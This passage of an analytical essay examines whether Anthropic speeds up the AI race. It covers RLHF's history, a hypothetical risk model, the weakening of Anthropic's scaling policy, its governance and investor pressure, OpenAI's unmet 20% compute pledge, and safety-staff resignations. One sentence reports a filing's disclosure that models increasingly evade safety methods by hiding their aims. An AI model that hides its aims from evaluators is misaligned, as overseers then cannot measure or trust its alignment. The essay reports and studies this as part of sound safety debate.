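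Finke would therefore start with a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would propose the conditions, which would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the countries accepted the conditions, they would raise the computing limit in steps as AI met them. If they could not agree within five years, they could extend the pause by two years or end it.

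A country could also withdraw after an extraordinary event by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would have time to restart their own work. An open withdrawal would be much less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other members could respond as soon as they received notice.

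This answers the fear of a permanent ban well, since the pause would expire unless countries agreed to continue it. But a country eager to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the pause to expire. MIRI would rather make the halt last until someone shows that ending it is safe. The choice depends on whether it is worse to end a necessary pause too early or to keep an unnecessary one for decades. Someone who puts the chance of extinction near 10% has reason to worry more about ending it too early, but a government deciding whether to sign may care more about being able to leave.

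### Evidence that would help

American companies could test how much China depends on them by blocking distillation and tracking Chinese progress on tests with secret questions. If the gap widened well beyond seven months, a lone American slowdown would look safer. If export controls tightened at the same time, comparing Chinese companies that relied heavily on distillation with those that didn't would help separate the two effects.

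Governments could test inspections without waiting for a treaty. The United States and an ally could have a team try to hide a large training run in one of several data centers while inspectors looked for it. If the inspectors usually found it within weeks, a pause could hold even with a small lead. If they took a year, Gan's countries would lose the race before they knew about it.

Only negotiations can show whether China would accept such an agreement. An offer of mutual inspections at a few data centers would commit neither country to a pause, and if one refused, the other would learn a good deal about how long a slowdown was likely to last.

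## Whether a safety-focused company speeds up the race

A slowdown is harder to maintain when more companies are racing, and Anthropic's founders added one. Some critics, including a few former employees, think this made the danger worse. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he quit Anthropic after almost two years partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with the company in it. He believes Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race.

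### How a careful company could add to the danger

A safety-focused company can speed up the race most directly by competing. A strong new Claude model gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release their own next models sooner. Zarkesh thinks this pressure has led both companies to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic also attracts capital. Its computing contracts run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and orders that large encourage chipmakers to build factories whose chips any developer can buy later. This spending speeds up the field only to the extent that investors would not have put the same money into another AI company.

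Rivals can copy capabilities as well as safety practices. Anthropic generally keeps its capabilities research private, but Zarkesh thinks the company has still sped up Chinese companies by giving them a stronger model to distill. Safety research can also speed up the race if it makes a product easier to sell.

A company known for caution can also make the race respectable. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical history of the founders, reports that when they left OpenAI in 2021, prominent people in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply to the new company and wealthy allies invested in it. Some of those engineers might otherwise have refused to build frontier AI.

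Amodei grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thinks the race to the top outweighs this and that Anthropic's record of sacrifices shows the strategy is working. He believes that a sizable number of developers can build powerful AI anyway, and that how they do it therefore matters a great deal.

### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic's early behavior supports him. It trained its first version of Claude about half a year before OpenAI started the chatbot boom by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept Claude for safety research. If Claude was good enough to start the boom, Anthropic delayed it by about half a year and gave up the chance to be first.

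In March 2023 Anthropic said that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating what its best models could do. By then it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had heard from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front of AI development, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front. The commenter noted that Claude still seemed ahead of publicly available competitors when it came out, and worried that OpenAI and Anthropic were already speeding each other up.

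The argument became angrier in 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that it beat GPT-4. A critic claims in *What could be more topical on the EAF* that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and never acknowledged a change of policy. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying in an old podcast interview that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than other organizations'.

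In its 2023 essay, Anthropic did not rule out releasing the best model on the market, and people who dealt with the company at the time disagree about what its leaders told them. Still, Anthropic was plainly more reluctant to lead in 2022, when it held Claude back, than when it released Claude 3.

The 2022 decision also shows how little one company's restraint can achieve. Anthropic waited, and OpenAI started the boom anyway.

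### Did human feedback help safety or sell chatbots?

The longest-running version of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers show people pairs of outputs from a model and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first to produce outputs that the second rates highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others used the method to teach software to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People judged less than 1% of what the software did.

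Christiano saw RLHF as a first step toward working on harder alignment problems. For example, researchers could hardly study how a model fools its human judges until they had trained one to please those judges. Anthropic agrees that RLHF was safety research and says its own later methods would have been impossible without it.

Critics reply that RLHF turned an awkward text predictor into a product. Oliver Habryka, the main critic in the comments on Christiano's defense, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and that at least half of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF. He doubted that others would soon have done the same work, because he believed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had built their own systems for this kind of training.

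Christiano thought ordinary training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. He believed that ChatGPT caused a sensation because people had not realized how good language models already were, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared.

The two men then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of total investment in AI that year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that and guessed that the increase would bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. Counting everything, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly toward general-purpose AI and feared a race between Microsoft and Google.

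Within weeks, Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that was hostile to some of its users. Habryka took this hostility as a sign that a chatbot trained without RLHF was not commercially viable. But he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

RLHF probably both gave researchers something to build on and helped sell chatbots. By Habryka's own figures, it accounted for at least four to eight weeks of the acceleration, which is a real downside but not an enormous one.

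Christiano thought that critics had a better case against safety researchers for helping to train large language models at all. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* makes that case, drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Amodei wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with, so that he could apply RLHF to it, and he helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He insisted on using ten thousand chips at once for GPT-3, when a few dozen counted as a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should go as fast as possible and then hold the model back while working on safety.

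In 2020 he and several other future founders of Anthropic also published "scaling laws", which describe how performance improves with more data, computing power and model size. DeepMind then put more resources into language models in response to GPT-3. The critic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later, and that the future founders of Anthropic removed most of the obstacles.

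That estimate is far larger than Habryka's, but it is also a much looser guess from someone who admits to giving only one side. Because it concerns what the founders did at OpenAI, it is a reason to doubt their judgment about when going faster is safe, but it does not show that founding Anthropic sped anything up.

### At the frontier in 2026

Anthropic no longer stays behind the leaders. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's index in late October. By November 19, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index and was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's. So Anthropic was at or near the top, but the leader could change within weeks.

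Anthropic's aims for AI that builds AI are less clear. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement had begun at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that developers must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". In November he asked for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But according to Zarkesh, the company's leaders were at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think it desirable to push toward recursive self-improvement.

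Zarkesh is not the only former employee to raise this concern. Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September with a note saying that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (reproduced in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe.

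One defense of going fast is that a careful company can build a lead and then use that time for alignment. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks this is Anthropic's real aim and expects the company to get less than a month from it. The close scores in November make that believable. A month of research with a very capable model might be valuable, but it is a small gain from several years of competition.

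Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that a plan for the good companies to accelerate is functionally the same as the openly nationalist plan to beat everyone else, because both start from the belief that "we are the good guys". If several developers believe this about themselves, they will all speed up, even though at most one of them can be the safest.

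Zarkesh thinks the belief also distorts Anthropic's judgment. The company justifies being at the frontier by pointing to its distrust of others who might lead, so thinking better of OpenAI would make its own acceleration harder to defend. He worries that this makes it harder for Anthropic to accept a common speed limit that puts it at a disadvantage. But he gives the company a great deal of credit for its recent sacrifices, including delaying a training run and moving researchers to safety work.

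### What would have happened without Anthropic?

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic's founders had chosen differently. If they had stayed at OpenAI, it might have moved faster with their skills or more carefully under their influence. If they had gone to universities, frontier AI companies would have lost some of the people who best understood how to scale up language models. Anthropic's investors might have backed a less cautious startup or put their money into something other than AI.

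The leading models in November 2026 had such similar scores that removing one company would barely have changed the best score that week. But the company may still have sped up the race, because its rivals may have got that far partly by trying to beat it.

One company can also easily get too much credit or blame, but Anthropic could have had a large effect on investment even if dozens of other companies and events did too. When Habryka attributed $10 billion of investment to ChatGPT, Christiano objected that similar claims about every important product and decision would add up to far more than the real variation in investment. He later corrected himself, because the variances of independent causes add up, not the sizes of their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion.

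### Acceleration against safer models: an example

Some hypothetical numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 50% without the careful company. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano gives this figure for a world that develops AI as fast as it can.

The company builds a quarter of all frontier models and makes them 30% less dangerous than its rivals' models would have been. Rivals copy enough of its practices to make their own models 10% less dangerous. The average model then becomes 15% less dangerous, half from the company's own models and half from copying.

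Against this, the company makes advanced AI arrive *m* months earlier, and the world loses that much time for safety research. If a year of research removes a share *d* of the remaining risk, and the average model is less dangerous by a share *f*, the chance of catastrophe becomes

50% × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)^(*m*/12).

| Do rivals copy? | Risk removed by a year of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if AI arrives 6 months earlier | Acceleration at which the company does more harm than good |
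|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | 45% | 18.5 months |
| No | 10% | 49% | 8.9 months |
| Yes | 50% | 60% | 2.8 months |
| No | 50% | 65% | 1.3 months |

Whether the company's benefits outweigh the harm of speeding up the race depends mostly on how productive safety research is. Losing six months of safety research does little harm if that research is slow, and a safer model is worth having early. But if research is fast, the work done in those six months could have prevented more danger than the company's own care does. So people who expect a slowdown to be very useful have more reason to worry about acceleration.

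Amodei thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, which puts him closer to the bottom rows of the table and makes Anthropic harder to defend. On those assumptions, the company has to be confident that it has hastened AI by less than about three months, or that it makes models much safer than the example supposes. He might reply that time lost years ago was worth less than time lost now. Christiano made a similar point about 2018, when few people were working on the danger. As with the 2023 pause, this reply works better for laboratory research than for treaties and inspections.

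The table also assumes that, without Anthropic, a less careful company would have built Anthropic's quarter of the models. If nobody would have, Anthropic is an extra source of danger. Suppose three equally dangerous rivals pose 3 units of danger in total. Anthropic's presence lowers that to 2.7, but Anthropic adds 0.7 of its own. The total is then 3.4, which is 13% more danger before counting any acceleration. The rivals would have to make their models 23% less dangerous, not 10%, to keep the total at 3.

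Anthropic can also change the answer by slowing everyone down. If its lobbying led to a 60-day waiting period that governments would not otherwise have adopted, the estimated delay of 126 days would cancel about two thirds of the acceleration. The chance of catastrophe in the third row would fall from 60% to 47%. This is a strong argument for Anthropic's campaign for pacing, but it depends on Congress passing a law.

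*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a post by MIRI's Nate Soares, reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. Soares is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary.

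### The complaint that caution has paralyzed safety work

Some people think the AI safety community worries far too much about acceleration. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* argues that almost any work can seem to speed up AI, so people who care about the danger avoid useful work. Some refuse jobs at frontier companies. Others keep alignment research secret or avoid whole topics, such as interpretability, because the results might improve capabilities.

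MIRI, for example, decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. Someone involved later said the group had been too cautious even in talking to other alignment researchers, without enough evidence that talking would do harm.

The essay argues that if worried people leave the field, AI development will slow slightly, but others will still build AI with less concern for safety. Frontier companies will hire fewer alignment researchers. Governments will also hear from fewer distinguished AI researchers who think there is a problem, which makes a legally enforced pause less likely.

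Christiano's estimate of his own influence supports part of this. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the hundred people who had most accelerated AI, and that it brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. If he is roughly right, most researchers have little reason to worry about how much a single paper speeds up AI.

One commenter accepts most of the costs but rejects any general rule. The commenter thinks someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety should keep checking what they are working on, whether they have any influence, and whether their colleagues are changing their mind instead. The commenter also recommends that alignment researchers work privately on ideas that others are bound to find on the way to advanced AI, and publish once somebody else has. The essayist replies that people should just ask what reduces the danger, because fear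 makes them take vague harms more seriously than equally vague benefits.

Judging case by case seems right, and it favors some kinds of work much more than others. An interpretability researcher who publishes a paper probably speeds up AI very little, while a company that trains one of the world's two or three best models could speed it up a lot. The paralysis argument is therefore a better defense of a worried graduate student than of Anthropic. It also addresses only people who withdraw individually, and its writer does not object to every attempt to slow AI through governments.

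The claim that resignations achieve little looks weaker after Coxon's, which drew public support from colleagues who stayed. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. But Coxon's resignation got this much attention partly because people inside the company could confirm the warning, which they could not have done if they had all left years ago.

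### What would settle the question

Anthropic's delayed training run could help test whether the company speeds up its rivals. OpenAI's embedded assessors could ask to see whether OpenAI changed its launch dates and training plans in response. If OpenAI slows down too, competition from Anthropic was probably part of what had been driving it. If OpenAI continues exactly as before, Anthropic accelerates its rivals less than critics fear. One delay is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI might have changed its plans for its own reasons.

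Planning records from earlier years would help more. They could show whether companies moved up a release, bought more chips or shifted staff to recursive self-improvement because of a new Claude model. They might also show why a company adopted a safety practice and whether it did more than announce it. Companies have little reason to volunteer these records, but a court or legislature could demand them.

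Researchers could also ask Anthropic's employees and investors what they would have done if the company had not existed. Their answers would be biased, since few people like to think they helped speed up something dangerous. Job offers that employees turned down would be better evidence. If most employees had offers from other frontier companies, Anthropic mainly changed where they worked, but if most were leaving universities or other industries, it added people to the race.

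## Whether safety commitments survive commercial pressure

Regardless of how Anthropic has affected the speed of the AI race, its participation is easier to defend if it keeps its safety promises when doing so hurts its business. So far it has kept some and dropped others. In February 2026, it refused terms that the Pentagon demanded, which brought severe retaliation. The same week, it withdrew its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

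### Where the pressure comes from

Anthropic has to order computing power years before it knows how much it can sell. In the amended prospectus that it filed on November 10, shortly before its stock market listing, it reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the filing's schedule, from which these averages follow:

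| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic may have to pay for some of this capacity even if the capacity sits idle, so pausing training would save less money than one might expect. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, it would take in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than its commitments for the next twelve months. The revenue is also less certain than the bills, because many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic tells investors it must "expand revenue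 rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that it had $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. Together these would cover its financial commitments for about two and a half years even if it sold nothing, though not its salaries and other costs. It can therefore afford a pause of a few months, but a pause of several years would be much harder to afford, as would a short one that permanently lost customers to a rival.

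Rivals' releases make even short delays expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had compared poorly with OpenAI's for a time, though he also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. If revenue grows 47% a quarter, delaying all growth by six weeks would make later revenue about 16% lower, a loss of some $4 billion in the fourth quarter. Delaying a release would probably cost less, because existing models can still win new customers.

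Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of the first three quarters of 2026, a weaker record than the two consecutive profitable quarters Karpf described. It lost $567 million in the third quarter after spending $5.0 billion on computing at short notice and taking a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

Investors can apply pressure through the terms of their funding. In October, Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Zinner reports that only $10 billion of Google's conditional financing was still available after it bought shares in November. If Anthropic slowed down and missed such targets, it could lose financing just when it needed the money. Zinner also notes that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights is not evidence that any supplier has used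 them to pressure Anthropic.

Employees have a personal stake in the share price. Dina (2026) reports in *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Much of their wealth therefore still depended on later prices. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which weakens the selfish motive, but a person who plans to give billions to good causes may come to see a high share price as morally important.

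### Who could make Anthropic stop

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), without giving its new shareholders control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides power among five classes of stock:

| Holder | Class | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The seven founders, through one company | F (a single share) | 50.1% of general shareholder votes |
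| The public and other ordinary shareholders | A | The other 49.9% |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Votes on certain limited matters |
| Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | N | No vote, except where the law requires one |

Anthropic says ordinary shareholders generally cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders wanted this partly to protect themselves from outside shareholders. So if the founders want to slow down, investors can sell their shares or refuse to lend, but they can't vote the founders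 out. The arrangement also makes it hard for anyone else to slow the company when the founders want to go fast.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law protects directors who give up profit for safety but does little to make them do so. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, although people without shares would suffer most of the damage from a catastrophe. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold stock worth $2 million, or 2% of the shares if that is less. Courts also accept any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve it.

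The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to represent those wider interests. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They elect four of the seven directors, so they could replace a board majority that ignored danger. But the trust can't order the company to cancel a training run. It would have to persuade its directors or appoint new ones, and the directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

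Even the board's role is unclear. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier says he has seen no explicit rule that decisions about releasing a dangerous model must go to the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust did have a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But in early October, one of the four board seats the trust could fill had been empty since May. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and Amodei could break a tie.

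As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a national security think tank. The trust gains power over time because the founders' special share disappears once their joint company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

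OpenAI gives outsiders a clearer right to stop a release, at least on paper. Its nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of the foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. In 2023 OpenAI's previous board dismissed Altman, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over AI safety, but the episode shows that a legal right gives a board little power if staff and investors side with the chief executive.

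### What Anthropic tells investors about slowing down

Mowshowitz says Anthropic does not promise in its prospectus to limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own. It will host embedded evaluators, but wants the rest of the program to apply to the whole industry. It also describes recursive self-improvement as central to its business and expects to lose to rivals without it. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

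Anthropic's S-1 filing discloses some of the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also tells investors that its models are getting around some of its safety methods more easily, for instance by hiding their aims, which may make their alignment harder to measure. These are good reasons to slow down, and the same filing also gives reasons not to do so alone.

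Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company covers what AI could cost its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to describe risks to investors, so the omission is little evidence about Anthropic in particular. Public benefit corporations have to report separately on how they serve other people, and Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's reporting describes effort more than results. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets the goal of solving "the technical problems of AI safety" and ends with a commentary by the trust, where the trustees could publicly criticize the company.

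A company's lawyers will usually avoid promising restraint in a prospectus, since investors could sue over a broken promise. Eleven days after trading began, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay and other voluntary steps. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus had suggested that the company would not go that far alone. Shareholders could not vote against these steps, so the founders' control seems to have protected a decision made for safety here.

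### The promise to stop, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy once committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its models got ahead of its safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels loosely modeled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set tests and safeguards for each level. It allowed an exception to the pause in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

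In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy around capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to automate AI research. It wanted more flexibility after a year of using the first version. It also extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed, poor tests. Anthropic kept the promise to stop but widened the exception, so that it could now lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because its own models would then add little to the danger. Critics complained that it had also dropped a promise to define the next safety level before reaching the current one.

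Anthropic made a narrower change in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model. Its new security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop employees from stealing a model's weights if they already had access to systems that process them. Anthropic considered that threat beyond what this level of security was meant to handle. The change may have been sensible, since such employees are very hard to stop, but because Anthropic made it days before the standard took effect, it looked like the company was lowering the standard to one it could meet.

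Anthropic made its largest revision in February 2026, when it separated the safeguards it would adopt alone from those it thought the whole industry needed, and withdrew its promise to stop development unilaterally. Time magazine reported that the company would now delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told the magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors kept going. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

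Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He liked the emphasis on openness but worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever causing alarm.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop or delay | What would excuse it from doing so |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Safeguards fall behind capabilities | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
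| October 2024 | It cannot provide the required protection | Also a frontier rival that passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | It leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant | Not being the leader |

Over two and a half years, an exception for emergencies became the normal case. Frontier companies now overtake each other within weeks, so Anthropic will often be able to say it is not clearly ahead. The promise is now weakest in a close race, when commercial pressure is greatest.

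Anthropic's reason is still serious. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses alone reduces the danger only slightly, and the same is probably true of a company with several close rivals. A firm promise can also distort the evidence, since testers who know that one bad result will halt the company have a reason not to find it. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic never stopped a training run under its old promise. After that promise ended, it interrupted training after two incidents in July 2026 and delayed another run in November. The written rule may have mattered less than who was in charge and how worried they were.

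Those interruptions were voluntary, though, and critics argue that companies could choose differently. California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published safety frameworks since January 2026, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes during the third quarter. The law also allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification, so a company can openly withdraw a commitment without penalty.

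### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise that was easier to measure. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to working out how to control AI much smarter than people. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike aimed to do this within four years.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had never provided the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for much smaller amounts.

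Even if OpenAI had meant to deliver, the wording left it a lot of room. The 20% applied only to the computing power it had in 2023. If its computing power doubled every year, the same amount would be only 2.5% of the total after three years. OpenAI also had four years to provide it, so nobody could point to a date by which it had clearly broken its word. The team had no contract to enforce, and no outside body was checking how much it received.

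A better promise would specify a share of current computing power, a deadline and who will measure it. Gan found that Anthropic has only a rough estimate of how much of its research computing goes to safety, so even a sincere company would need better records first.

### Three departures

Coxon, Benton and Robinson all left frontier companies in the late summer and autumn of 2026, but they did not make the same complaint.

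Jacob Coxon objected to OpenAI and Anthropic's goal, accusing both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said neither company was acting responsibly. If he is right, better safety reports or more computing power for alignment would not be enough, because the companies should not be trying to build self-improving AI this soon.

Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) about two weeks after leaving the team. He thinks every frontier company spends too little on safety, mostly because of competition. He writes that many of his former colleagues want to do what is right, and many are terrified of the systems they are building. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. In his view, merely holding AI progress at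 its current pace could be "a win", but he doubts there will be the political will for it while the public can't see what the companies are doing. So he was joining METR to help show that independent checks are possible.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's job makes his complaint worth taking seriously, since the public relies on those reports to judge whether a model is safe. But outsiders would find it hard to check a complaint about culture, because most of the evidence is inside OpenAI.

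People who resign in protest may not be representative of employees, and many equally well-informed colleagues stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and used to manage Benton, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade, but he considers current models low-risk. The departures are better evidence that serious people inside the companies are frightened than that the companies have broken particular promises.

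### Should the others leave too?

On October 8, Bengio called for safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Commercial pressure strengthens his case, because if a company will drop a safety commitment once it becomes too expensive, its safety staff may mainly be making its products easier to trust and sell.

Benton describes safety researchers who fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they leave, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. The fear about replacements is reasonable, because few people have experience aligning frontier models and somebody has to notice when a training run goes wrong. Those who stay can also confirm or deny what the company tells the public, as Coxon's colleagues did.

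Anthropic employees have another reason to stay. They hold special voting shares, and if Mowshowitz is right that they can help the founders overrule the trust, their views could matter in a crisis. If the employees most worried about safety left, the remaining workforce would be more likely to support going fast.

The argument that "my replacement would be worse" can justify staying at a company whatever it does. Someone who relies on it should decide in advance what would make them leave, such as a release over the safety team's objections, and tell a person outside the company. They should also ask whether they have changed any decision in the past year. A researcher who has delayed a dangerous training run has a good case for staying. One who only writes up the results afterwards might do as much good at METR. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a researcher can leave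 either company without necessarily losing access to its models, although both companies can redact what METR publishes.

### When companies did give something up

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave up any revenue from that version and gave rivals a chance to win over its customers. The loss was probably short-lived, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Cancelling a release does not by itself stop a company from using the model in its own research, which is the use Amodei's waiting period would restrict.

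The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, so it could have forced this cancellation even if OpenAI's management had objected. But the committee is not fully outside OpenAI, and Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The cancellation is much better evidence that OpenAI's checks work if the committee was ready to insist on it than if management could just as easily have gone ahead with the release.

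Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was more expensive. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, though it said it had kept similar limits.

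The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. It accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

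The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The fight threatened much more than the contract. Anthropic tells investors that it could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay or forgo purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. But Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, so most customers were evidently not scared away. The refusal may even have helped Anthropic with people who admired the decision.

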